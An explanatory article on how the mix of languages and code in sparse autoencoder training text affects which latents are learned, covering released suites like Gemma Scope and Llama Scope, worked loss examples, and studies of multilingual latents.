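# Multilingual and Code Data in Training Sparse Dictionaries, and How Well They Cover Cross-Lingual Features

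## What a sparse dictionary is and what text the released ones were trained on

A large language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The activation carries what the model has computed about the token and its context up to that layer, but the individual numbers rarely correspond to nameable concepts. Sparse dictionaries break activations into parts that are easier to interpret. The most common kind, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. People can then inspect and label the entries, and use them to look for concepts such as deception or violent content inside the model.

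An SAE learns only from the activations a language model produces on a chosen body of text. English is by far the most common language on the web, so a dictionary trained on web text could lack entries for concepts that appear mainly in other languages or in program code, even where the language model handles them well. Such gaps would matter when using a dictionary to detect harmful text in languages with little text online.

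### Features and latents

The case for sparse dictionaries rests on two hypotheses, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) sets out before describing the dictionaries that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations. The superposition hypothesis is that the network represents more concepts than an activation has numbers, by using directions that are almost at right angles. If both are true, the concepts can be found in the activations, but they don't line up with individual numbers, so finding them requires a search for their directions.

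A feature is a concept as the language model represents it. A latent is an entry the dictionary has learned, with its own direction and a firing strength on each token. Much of the literature, including Templeton and colleagues, uses "feature" for both. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) switched to "latent" for the dictionary's entries to keep the two apart. This distinction is essential for questions about language, because a model may have a feature for some Serbian idiom while the dictionary has no latent for it. Coverage is the extent to which a model's features have a matching latent that fires when the feature is present.

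### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Write x for an activation, a list of n numbers. An SAE with M latents has two parts. The encoder turns x into M firing strengths, f(x):

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation of the activation, x̂:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, so x̂ is b_dec plus a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its latent fires. M, the dictionary width, is much larger than n. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers, and *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained dictionaries for that model with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents.

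The function σ keeps most strengths at exactly zero. Lieberum and colleagues use a version with the name JumpReLU: each latent has its own learned threshold, a raw score above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero. Training then minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the dictionary fails to reconstruct. ‖f(x)‖₀ counts the latents that fire on the token, and λ sets the penalty for each one. The dictionary's L0 is the average of that count over many tokens.

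A toy case shows the trade. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others for tourist attractions and for transit infrastructure. Suppose a dictionary held just those three and an activation had only three numbers (the values below are invented, and real activations have thousands). The token is "Bridge", in a sentence about driving over the Golden Gate Bridge, and its activation is (4.1, 4.2, 1.4). The Golden Gate latent has the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) and fires at strength 5. The tourist-attraction latent has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and fires at strength 2. The transit latent scores below its threshold and stays at zero. With no offset, the decoder's sum is

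5 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (4, 4.2, 1.6)

This misses the true activation by (0.1, 0, −0.2), a squared error of 0.05. With λ at 0.1 and two latents firing, the loss is 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25. If the transit latent also fired and removed the remaining error completely, the error term would drop to zero but the penalty would rise to 0.3, so the loss is lower without that latent. Removing the tourist-attraction latent would raise the loss to at least 2.87. A faint part of an activation can thus stay in the reconstruction error only because a latent for it would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error.

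Developers differ in how they enforce sparsity. Templeton et al. penalised the total strength of the firing latents instead of their number, which is known to pull those strengths below their proper values. He et al. dropped the penalty and kept only the 50 strongest latents on each token during training, then switched to a fixed threshold that lets 50 fire on average. McDougall, Conmy et al. (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, penalised departures from a target L0, with targets between 10 and 150. These choices affect a dictionary's quality, but what it learns still comes from the training text, because in every variant the loss is an average over that text's tokens.

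Width matters too, since a wider dictionary has room for more concepts. It is unknown how wide a dictionary a large model needs. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and still thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features there. About 65% of the latents in the widest one were dead, meaning they never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens.

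### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models. This is usually measured by the language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text in many training sets. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) cites Common Crawl statistics showing that English is the main language of roughly 40–45% of pages in recent snapshots, followed by Russian at about 6–7%, while Serbian has about 0.2–0.27%. For each Serbian page, there are therefore about 150 to 225 English pages and 22 to 35 Russian ones.

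Karne argues that "low-resource" is a matter of degree. Russian has much more text than Serbian but much less than English. The amount of text also varies within Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Serbia's internet domain registry estimated in 2016 that the ratio of Latin to Cyrillic was about 70 to 30. If that ratio holds in Common Crawl, which nobody in this literature has checked, Serbian in Cyrillic makes up well under a tenth of one percent of its pages.

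Most of the dictionaries in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's suite for its Gemma 2 models, were trained on 8 billion tokens. If those tokens had followed Common Crawl's page shares, about 3.2 to 3.6 billion would have been English and 16 to 22 million Serbian, with perhaps 5 or 6 million of the Serbian tokens in Cyrillic. That is a fair amount of Serbian, though little of it would concern any one topic. These figures are only a guide to scale, because a language's share of pages can differ from its share of tokens, and developers filter and reweight crawled text before training on it, mostly without disclosing how.

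### The released dictionaries

Few researchers who use dictionaries on large models train their own. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk. Training a single dictionary can take far less. He and colleagues regenerated activations during training, and they report that one A100 graphics processor is enough to train a dictionary for a model of 8 billion parameters. Covering every layer at several widths takes much more compute, and the stated purpose of the public suites is to save others from repeating that work. Everyone who builds on a suite therefore depends on its developers' choice of training text.

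Five releases account for much of the published work. In the table, "none given" means that the developers' description of training has no figure.

| Dictionaries | Described by | Language model | Width (latents) | Training tokens | Languages and code in the training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs | Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | about 1M, 4M and 34M | None given | Text only, similar to parts of the model's pretraining text; no shares |
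| Gemma Scope | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 16K to 1M | 4 billion (16K wide), 16 billion (1M wide), 8 billion (all others) | Same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining text; no shares |
| Llama Scope | He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32K and 128K | None given | SlimPajama, which includes web pages, GitHub code, books and scientific papers; no percentages |
| Gemma Scope 2 | McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | 16K to 1M | None given | Same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text, with chat data added for the instruction-tuned models; no shares |
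| Qwen-Scope | the Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 32K to 128K | None given | "In-house pretraining data"; no breakdown |

The last column has the least detail. None of the five descriptions states what share of the text was in any particular language or what percentage was code. Llama Scope's description is the most open. Its training text was sampled from SlimPajama, a public corpus, in proportion to the corpus's parts: Common Crawl pages, a cleaned web collection called C4, GitHub, books, arXiv papers, the question-and-answer site StackExchange and others. The training text therefore included code, and anyone can download the corpus and count the languages. Outsiders cannot do that for the other four suites. Llama Scope's comparison with earlier releases lists the training data behind the Claude and Gemma Scope dictionaries as proprietary.

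Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope on text from the distribution Google used to pretrain the first Gemma models. They cite the Gemma 1 report but don't break that distribution down. McDougall and colleagues do the same with Gemma 3. They also made versions for the instruction-tuned models, which Google had further trained to follow users' requests. For these, they continued training the finished dictionaries on conversations, with user prompts from two public chat collections and replies generated by the Gemma models. They don't give the language shares of this conversation data either.

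A dictionary's latents give some indirect evidence of what text it was trained on. Templeton and colleagues found latents for type signatures and for errors in code. Latents that specific could hardly have formed without code in the training text, so the text used to train the Claude dictionaries very likely included some. Such latents can show that a kind of text was present, but not how much of it there was. A missing latent proves little, since a dictionary misses many concepts for reasons unrelated to language.

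### The model's text and the dictionary's text

People who call a dictionary "English-heavy" can mean two things, which have different remedies. One is that the language model learned mostly from English, which affects which features exist in the model and how well developed they are. The other is that the SAE's makers ran the model on mostly English text to train the dictionary, which affects which of those features the dictionary had a chance to learn.

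A dictionary may lack a latent for a concept that comes up mostly in Serbian for either of two reasons. If the language model saw little Serbian in training, its activations on a Serbian sentence may carry only a weak trace of the concept, or none. Adding Serbian to the dictionary's training text will not help much in that case, because a dictionary can only rebuild what the activations contain. If the model learned Serbian well but the dictionary's training text had almost none, the feature exists but no latent matches it, and the information ends up in the reconstruction error or spread thinly over latents for other things. A new dictionary, trained on the same model with more Serbian text, could recover the feature. A linear probe, a simple classifier that works on the raw activations, is a quicker check. If it can detect the concept where no latent does, the problem is in the dictionary.

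A dictionary trained mostly on English can still work on other languages. If a model uses the same direction for a concept in every language, a latent learned from English sentences will also fire on Serbian ones. Templeton and colleagues report many multilingual latents, as well as latents that respond to images even though the dictionaries were trained only on text. The extent of this sharing has to be measured.

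The five suites differ in how closely the dictionaries' training text matches the models' own training data. The mismatch is clearest in Llama Scope, where Meta trained the model and a team led from Fudan University chose a public corpus for the dictionaries. It is milder in Gemma Scope, which uses activations from Gemma 2 on text that follows the distribution used for Gemma 1. Lieberum and colleagues do not say how the two generations' data differ. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries were trained on text resembling only parts of the model's training data, and that text included none of the chat-formatted data that Anthropic used to fine-tune the model. Gemma Scope 2 was designed to have a close match. The Qwen Team's wording suggests a close match for Qwen-Scope too, but leaves unclear whether the in-house text is the text the models were trained on.

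Matching the dictionary's training text closely to the model's is probably good practice for reconstruction, but it makes causes hard to tell apart. Karne, working mainly with Gemma 3 and Gemma Scope 2, found that latents miss the same content more often in Serbian than in English or Russian, and attributes this to which languages and scripts the model saw most in training. That may be right. But Gemma Scope 2's dictionaries were trained on text with the same distribution as the model's, so if Serbian was scarce in one, it was scarce in both, and scarcity in either could explain the result. The clean test is to hold the model fixed and change only the dictionary's training text.

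The quality figures released with the suites don't show how well a dictionary covers a rare language either. Developers usually report how much of the variation in activations the dictionary fails to explain, and how much worse the language model predicts text when the rebuilt activation replaces the real one. Lieberum et al., McDougall et al. and He et al. all compute these figures by default on text from the same distribution as the training text, so a rare language barely affects them. If Serbian makes up 0.25% of the tokens and the dictionary's error on Serbian is twice its error elsewhere, the higher error raises the overall average by only 0.25%, too little to notice in a results table.

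Some developers tested their dictionaries on text that differed from the training data in length or format, but they did not test the effect of changing the language. He et al. trained on pieces of 1,024 tokens and then tried documents of 8,192. Reconstruction error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data, and the number of latents firing per token rose from 50 to 55. On chat conversations run through the instruction-tuned version of Llama, they saw no significant loss of quality except in the dictionaries for the final layer. These results are encouraging for robustness in general, but they don't show whether a dictionary works equally well on Serbian or Swahili.

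A third body of text plays no part in training but is used to find out what each latent means. Researchers collect passages on which the latent fires strongly, and often have a language model write a short description of them, called an auto-interpretation label. The passages need not come from the dictionary's training text. Templeton and colleagues took theirs from Common Crawl and The Pile, a standard research corpus, and excluded their internal dataset. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions for He and colleagues, using the 20 strongest passages for each latent. If nearly all the passages are in English, the label will describe an English pattern and won't show whether the latent fires just as readily on Serbian.

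## How the mix of languages and code decides which latents are learned

An SAE's loss is an average over tokens, so each kind of text shapes the dictionary in proportion to its share of the training tokens. With a few simplifying assumptions, we can work out from this which features are likely to get their own latent and what happens to them when the training mixture changes.

### How the mixture sets a feature's frequency

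Split the training text into domains, one for each natural language and one for each programming language. Let p_d be the share of tokens that come from domain d, so that the shares add up to 1. Let f_d be the probability that a given feature is present on a token from that domain (a rate, unrelated to the firing strengths f(x) in the loss). The feature's frequency over the whole mixture is then

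F = Σ p_d f_d

with the sum running over all domains. A feature that occurs only in Haskell code has F = p_Haskell × f_Haskell, so halving the amount of Haskell in the training text makes the feature half as frequent. A feature that occurs at the same rate everywhere has the same F whatever the mixture. Because the shares add up to 1, a developer who raises the frequency of Swahili features has to lower the frequency of features specific to some other language or to code.

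### Why rarity alone does not make a latent unprofitable

One might suspect that the sparsity penalty eliminates rare features. It doesn't, because the penalty applies only on tokens where a latent fires.

Suppose that a feature, when present, adds a vector of length a to the activation. If no latent matches it, the dictionary fails to rebuild that vector and the squared error goes up by a². A latent that rebuilds the vector exactly removes this error and adds λ to the loss for firing. On all other tokens the latent stays at zero and costs nothing. Averaged over the whole training text, the latent saves

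F × (a² − λ)

With a = 1 and λ = 0.1, each firing lowers the loss by 0.9, whether the feature appears on one token in a hundred or one in a hundred million. A low frequency makes the average reduction smaller but cannot make it negative. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) derives the same result for features with a = 1.

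Some dictionaries are trained without λ. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a TopK version on OpenAI's GPT-4. It keeps the k strongest latents on each token, and its training minimises only the reconstruction error. A latent that fires takes a slot that another latent could have used on that token. It takes no slot on tokens where it doesn't fire, so rarity still doesn't count against it.

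The derivation relies on Michaud and colleagues' assumptions that each latent fires for only one feature, that its direction lies within the space that feature occupies, and that different features occupy spaces at right angles to each other. They make these assumptions for convenience and acknowledge that real activations violate them. The formula above also assumes that the feature has the same strength a in every domain. If the strength varies, the saving becomes Σ p_d f_d (a_d² − λ), and some of its terms can be negative. For example, a model that knows little Swahili might represent a concept there with a strength of only 0.3, so a firing would remove 0.09 of error but add a sparsity penalty of 0.1. Weak representation can therefore make a latent increase the loss, which rarity alone can't do.

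Another assumption is that each feature sometimes appears without the others in the training text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, notes that if two features always occur together in the activations, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. This matters for languages with little text. If all the Swahili in a training mixture came from Bible translations, a dictionary could not reliably separate "Swahili" from "scripture in Swahili", however many tokens there were.

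### Limited width

With enough latents and enough training, a dictionary would learn every feature. When there are fewer latents than features, some features are left out. If two features have equal strength a and only one latent is available, giving it to the more frequent feature lowers the loss more, by the difference in frequency times (a² − λ). Repeating this comparison across all features leads to the rule, stated by Michaud and colleagues, that the best dictionary with M latents covers the M most frequent features. The mix of languages and code determines how frequent each feature is, and therefore which features a dictionary of a given width learns.

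A test on artificial data supports the claim that a dictionary can learn rare features if it is wide enough. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports on dictionaries with 16,384 latents, trained on activations built from 16,384 known features. On the rarest quarter of the features, its method reached an F1 score of about 0.95, where 1 would mean that the latents fired exactly when the features were present. In real models, however, the features probably far outnumber the latents in any dictionary.

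Templeton and colleagues measured the competition directly. They prompted Claude 3 Sonnet with a concept, such as the name of a physicist, and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each, and a person judged whether any description was specific to that concept. The dictionary with 34 million latents covered only about 60% of London's boroughs, though Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them and name tens of streets in many of them.

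Templeton and colleagues then took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name appeared in text resembling the dictionary's training data. Common elements almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones did not. In all four categories, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that still fire). The 34-million-latent dictionary had only about 12 million live latents, so a concept had an even chance at slightly less than one mention per 12 million tokens. When they rescaled the results by the number of live latents, the curves relating a concept's frequency to its chance of having a latent nearly coincided for all three dictionary sizes.

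They concluded that if a concept appears once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need on the order of a billion live latents to have one that uniquely represents it. They also pointed out that a missing latent doesn't always mean missing information. For example, a dictionary can represent New York City without a dedicated latent if one latent fires for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State. Their counts are rough because a text search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal.

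The cutoff can be restated for a single language. Write A for the number of live latents. A concept found only in domain d has an even chance of a latent when p_d f_d is about 1/A, so its rate within the domain must be at least

f_d ≈ 1 / (p_d × A)

With a million live latents and English at 95% of the tokens, an English-only concept needs to appear about once in 950,000 English tokens to get its own latent. If Swahili makes up 0.01% of the tokens, a Swahili-only concept needs to appear about once in 100 Swahili tokens. With 16,384 live latents, it would need to appear on 61% of them, and little besides the language itself is that common. These figures extend a rule that Templeton and colleagues found for single-word names in one model, so they are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

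Part of a dictionary's extra width also goes to concepts it already covers. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in the 1-million dictionary, two in the 4-million one and eleven in the 34-million one. The larger dictionaries also contained some new concepts, including a group of latents about earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites several studies in which many of the added latents were only narrower versions of existing ones. If most of the text is English, most of the material for such splitting is too, and a wider dictionary may learn more specific latents for San Francisco before it learns any for Mombasa.

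Michaud and colleagues worry about a more extreme case, in which some features vary along a curve or surface instead of a single direction. A dictionary can keep adding latents to cover such a shape, each reducing the error slightly. In one simulation, where the most common feature behaved this way, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. It is unclear whether this happens in practice. When they trained real dictionaries on artificial shapes whose strength also varied, which they consider more realistic, extra latents stopped reducing the error after about two per dimension.

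### Limited training

A latent learns mainly from the tokens on which it fires. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that latents that stop firing have little opportunity to learn. A feature that appears only a handful of times during training therefore gives latents few chances to learn its direction, even when the dictionary has unused width.

Templeton and colleagues reason that if a feature must appear some fixed number of times before a dictionary learns it, the training text has to grow in proportion to the number of features learned. Gao and colleagues found slower growth for dictionaries on GPT-4, where the number of tokens needed to reach convergence rose roughly as the 0.65 power of the number of latents. Doubling the number of latents took about 57% more tokens, which left about a fifth fewer tokens per latent. They say the trend has to break eventually,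 because the number of tokens per latent would otherwise approach zero. The trend may also understate how many tokens rare latents need, since convergence here means that the overall loss has stopped improving, and rare latents hardly affect it.

There is little direct evidence of features that were too rare to learn. One case comes from a collection of bird photographs, in which *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for a latent matching purple underparts. None of the four images retrieved for the best match showed the trait, and the paper explains that too few photographs showed it for the SAE to learn a dedicated latent.

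### Whose training text matters

Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency mattered in the model's training text or in the dictionary's, because the two were so similar. An informal experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) suggests that the dictionary's text matters on its own. The team found few latents specific to bioweapons in the 34-million-latent dictionary, added synthetic text on the subject to the dictionary's training mix, and got more specific latents from the same model.

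Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, reached a similar conclusion using physics text. They started with a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2B, with 16,384 latents trained on a general web corpus. They continued training one copy on 13.9 million tokens from that corpus that most resembled a small sample of physics papers, and another copy on the whole corpus. A token counted as covered if it was among the ten tokens that some latent most strongly promotes in the model's output. The copy trained on the selected text covered a much larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers. Vocabulary is a crude proxy for concepts, but the result agrees with the derivation, since selecting physics text raises p_d for physics.

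Muhamed and colleagues also tried changing how the loss is averaged. Ordinary training minimises the mean loss, which is why common text dominates. Tilted empirical risk minimisation replaces the mean over N tokens with (1/t) log((1/N) Σ exp(t × loss)), where a large t gives more weight to the tokens with the highest loss. For two tokens with losses of 1 and 3, the ordinary mean is 2, and the tilted value with t = 2 is about 2.7. If a dictionary's errors are larger on Swahili than on English, tilting would raise Swahili's influence without adding any Swahili text. They tested the method on subject areas, though, and it would also give more weight to tokens that are hard to reconstruct for reasons unrelated to language.

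### A worked example over 8 billion tokens

The table uses illustrative numbers to compare two training mixtures of 8 billion tokens each. The English-heavy mixture is 95% English and 0.01% Swahili, and the rest is other languages and code. The even mixture gives equal shares to 61 languages, or about 131 million tokens each. The table shows how often three kinds of concept would appear in each mixture, and how many live latents a dictionary would need for a 50% chance of covering each concept, using the rule of thumb from Templeton and colleagues.

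| Concept | Rate | Sightings, English-heavy | Sightings, even | Live latents needed, English-heavy | Live latents needed, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found only in Swahili | 1 in 10,000 Swahili tokens | 80 | about 13,000 | 100 million | about 610,000 |
| Found only in English | 1 in 1 million English tokens | 7,600 | about 130 | about 1.05 million | about 61 million |
| Found in every language | 1 in 1 million tokens | 8,000 | 8,000 | 1 million | 1 million |

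At 0.01% of 8 billion tokens, Swahili has 800,000 tokens, and a concept that occurs in one of every 10,000 of them appears 80 times. In the even mixture, Swahili has 131 million tokens, so the same concept appears about 13,000 times. English drops from 7.6 billion tokens to 131 million, so an English-only concept that occurs once per million English tokens appears about 130 times instead of 7,600.

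The Swahili concept in this example is a hundred times more common in Swahili than the English concept is in English. If it were as rare as the English concept, at one in a million tokens, it would appear less than once in the English-heavy mixture and about 130 times in the even one. The even mixture gives obscure concepts from all 61 languages the same chance of being learned, but at 8 billion tokens that chance is poor. It also contains no code, so a concept that exists only in code would never appear in it.

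With batches of 4,096 tokens, the size that Muhamed and colleagues used, 8 billion tokens make about 1.95 million training steps, and the Swahili concept would appear in at most 80 of them. It is unclear how many times a concept must appear for the dictionary to learn a latent for it, but 80 is very likely too few.

Common training methods could make this worse. Gao and colleagues, like Templeton and colleagues, count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens, and they train dead latents to reconstruct the error the others leave. Without measures like this, up to 90% of their latents died, compared with only 7% in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents. But a perfect latent for the Swahili concept would fire about once in 100 million tokens, so it would count as dead about nine times out of ten. The extra training could then pull it toward some other pattern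 before the concept appeared again. In the even mixture, it would fire about 16 times in every 10 million tokens and would almost never count as dead.

### Which concepts are at risk

The concept in the table's last row appears 8,000 times under each mixture. In the English-heavy mixture, about 7,600 of these occurrences come from English text and fewer than one comes from Swahili. The shortage of Swahili examples hardly matters if the model uses the same direction for the concept in both languages, since a latent learned from English can then represent it in Swahili too.

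The concepts at risk of being missed are therefore those that the model represents separately for a low-resource language, or that come up only in that language. These may include idioms, local slurs, coded political terms, and people or organisations rarely mentioned in other languages. In code, a construct that exists only in one little-used programming language is at similar risk. A language's share of the training text is a poor guide to how well a dictionary covers it unless one also knows how much of the model's representation of that language is shared with English.

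When a model represents a concept in similar but not identical directions across languages, a dictionary gains less from learning a separate latent for each language. Suppose the model represents a threat in Swahili by a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to the English one, both with strength 1. If the English latent fires on the Swahili threat, it leaves a squared error of 0.36. With λ at 0.1, replacing it with a separate Swahili latent would save only 0.36 per firing, compared with 0.9 if the English latent did not exist. If the dictionary does not add the Swahili latent, the difference between the two kinds of threat remains in the error.

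### Four points of failure

When a dictionary fails to flag a concept in a low-resource language, the failure can lie at any of four points:

1. The model lacks the feature, or represents it too faintly to be worth a firing.
2. The model has the feature, but no latent matches it.
3. A matching latent exists, but it doesn't fire on the text in question.
4. The latent fires, but whoever uses the dictionary misses it, because they wrote the label or set the alarm threshold from English examples.

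Of these failures, the mixture most directly controls missing latents, through F and its rank among the features competing for width.

A learned latent can fail to fire in two ways. One is that its threshold is too high for some languages. If English text gives a latent raw scores around 5, training may settle on a threshold of 3, and the latent then won't fire on Swahili text that scores 2.5, even though its direction is right. More Swahili in the mixture would push the threshold down.

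The other is absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes it as a general latent developing gaps wherever a more specific latent can take over. This lowers the sparsity penalty. On a Swahili threat, one latent for threats and one for Swahili together add 2λ to the penalty, while a single latent for threats in Swahili adds λ. The more Swahili the mixture contains, the more this merger reduces the total penalty, so adding Swahili text could in principle make the general threat latent less reliable on Swahili. A person monitoring only that latent would see more misses, even though the dictionary as a whole had improved.

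The English bias in labels can be severe. If Swahili makes up 0.01% of the candidate passages and a latent fires equally strongly in every language, the 20 strongest passages used to label it would include any Swahili only about one time in 500. Alarm thresholds can have a similar bias. If a latent typically reaches 5 on English threats and 3 on Swahili ones, an alarm set at 4 will catch most of the English threats but few of the Swahili ones. Both problems are easy to fix, since relabelling a latent or lowering an alarm threshold requires some Swahili examples but no new training.

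## Latents that respond to the same meaning in many languages

How well an English-heavy dictionary covers other languages depends on how much the language model shares representations across languages. Researchers have looked for this sharing by reading the passages on which a latent fires, and by changing a latent's strength to see whether the model's behaviour changes in several languages at once.

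### Landmarks and images

The best-known shared latent is the one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic reports in its summary for general readers that this latent fires on text about the bridge in English and other languages, including Japanese, Chinese and Greek. Latents for cities, people, chemical elements and scientific fields also responded to names or descriptions in many languages, and to images.

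Templeton and colleagues looked at the 20 passages on which a latent fired most strongly, along with a larger random sample, to work out what it responds to. For four latents, including the one for the bridge, they also had Claude 3 Opus score about 1,000 firings of each, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for a clean match. The strongest firings all matched the proposed meaning closely. They chose these four latents because they were easy to interpret, and they warn that the four are not representative. They claim more broadly that "many" latents are multilingual, but give no number.

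The scoring test also checks only whether the concept is present when the latent fires. It doesn't measure how often the latent fires when a Greek sentence mentions the bridge, which someone using the latent as a detector would need to know.

In one respect, the images are better evidence than the foreign-language passages. The dictionaries learned from text alone, so no latent can have learned its direction from a photograph. If the bridge latent fires on a photograph, the model must be using much the same direction for the picture as for the words. The dictionaries' training text may well have included some Japanese, though, so a latent that fires on the Japanese passages could have learned its direction partly from Japanese text.

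### Grammatical categories

*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested sharing more systematically, on categories such as number, gender and tense. The study used two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B, which was trained on text that was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built to support 23 languages. For each model, the researchers trained a dictionary on the middle layer using 250 million tokens of The Pile, which is mostly English. Each dictionary had eight latents for every number in an activation, or about 33,000 for Llama.

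They first checked how well the Llama dictionary could rebuild activations from other languages, using a measure called loss recovered. A score of 100% means the model predicts text as well from the rebuilt activations as from the real ones, and 0% means it does no better than with the activations set to zero. The dictionary scored 93% for English and French, 92% for Indonesian, 90% for German and Dutch, 88% for Japanese, 86% for Finnish, 85% for Turkish and 81% for Chinese. These are decent scores for a dictionary trained mostly on English, but Chinese fell 19 points short of a perfect score, compared with 7 for English, and the test covered only languages with plenty of text online.

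To find the latents for a grammatical category, they took sentences from Universal Dependencies, a collection in which annotators have marked the grammatical properties of each word. For each language and category, they added up the activations of a sentence's tokens and trained a linear probe to predict the category from the total. They then estimated how much each latent contributed to the probe's answer, using a method called attribution patching. It compares a sentence that has the property with a reference sentence that lacks it:

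estimated effect of a latent ≈ (change in the probe's score per unit of the latent's strength) × (difference in the latent's strength between the two sentences)

Suppose a latent has an activation of 4 on a plural sentence and 0 on its singular counterpart, and each unit of activation raises the probe's score for "plural" by 0.5. Its estimated effect is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The slope, 0.5 here, can change between the two sentences, so the actual estimate combined the slopes at ten points between them.

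A few latents accounted for most of the effect, so the researchers kept the 32 most influential ones for each probe and compared the lists across languages. The overlap, measured as the number of shared latents divided by the number of distinct latents across the lists, reached 50% for some categories. For two lists of 32, that would be about 21 shared latents. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Overlap was larger for categories that exist in more languages, such as number. With few exceptions, it was about the same in Llama and Aya.

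Some of this overlap may come from latents that matter for grammar in general. However, the sets of shared latents for different grammatical values, such as past tense and singular number, overlapped by 13.9% on average, which suggests that most shared latents are tied to particular categories. The overlap between singular number and masculine gender was higher, at 40.6%, probably because many languages mark both on the same word.

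They then set groups of latents to zero and measured how well the probes still worked. They counted a latent as multilingual if it was on the top-32 list for at least two languages. Removing all the multilingual latents lowered the Llama probes' average performance to 61%, which they describe as near chance. If chance is 50%, some information remained. Removing only the quarter of these latents that were influential in the most languages lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for nearly all of the drop.

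This was likely to degrade the probes, because the researchers had picked the latents for their influence on those same probes. Two languages is also a low threshold for calling a latent "multilingual", since one shared only by Spanish and Portuguese would pass. The result for the top quarter is more convincing because it doesn't depend on latents that barely met that threshold. The test shows which latents the probes relied on, but the model may not use the same ones when it generates text.

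To address that gap, Brinkmann and colleagues had the models translate between English, French, German and Turkish while forcing a single latent to fire. For each category, they chose by hand the multilingual latent with the clearest pattern. At each step of the translation, they set that latent to a multiple of its highest recorded strength over 20 million tokens of multilingual web text. They left the reconstruction error untouched so that only the chosen latent changed.

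An intervention succeeded if the probe gave the translation a different label, such as past tense instead of present. Each setting was tested on 64 examples. Changing one latent often flipped the category, though for some categories it often didn't. The other categories rarely changed at the same time. For example, forcing the past-tense latent on usually left number and gender unchanged.

This is good evidence that the model uses some of these latents when it writes in several languages, but the intervention strengths had to be tuned separately for each category and language, often to well above natural levels. Some interventions failed, and some produced nonsense. Some latents that strongly affected a probe had little effect on the translations. A latent that can force a plural verb in German at several times its normal strength may still contribute little to ordinary German text.

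### Following a question from one language to another

Brinkmann and colleagues studied one layer at a time. Researchers at Anthropic have tried to follow a whole computation from question to answer, using a related kind of dictionary called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder reads the input to a layer's MLP (the part of the layer that processes each token separately) and uses a few latents to predict the MLP's output, whereas an SAE uses a few latents to rebuild its own input. In the cross-layer version, latents in one layer help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

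Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a sparse dictionary with 30 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. For a given prompt, they computed which latents influenced which others, dropped the unimportant ones and grouped the rest by meaning, by hand. To test the resulting diagram, they suppressed or boosted groups of latents in the original model and checked that the later steps changed as predicted.

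*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* tested prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in several languages. According to Anthropic's overview, the same core latents for smallness and oppositeness fired whatever the language of the question. Together they activated a concept of largeness, which the model then put into the right language. Sharing across languages also increased with model size, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than a smaller model did. A blogger's review of the paper adds that the shared latents were mostly in the middle layers, with language-specific ones near the input and output. The review also says the team could separately swap the operation (from antonym to synonym), the word ("small" for "hot") or the language, and the model's answer changed accordingly.

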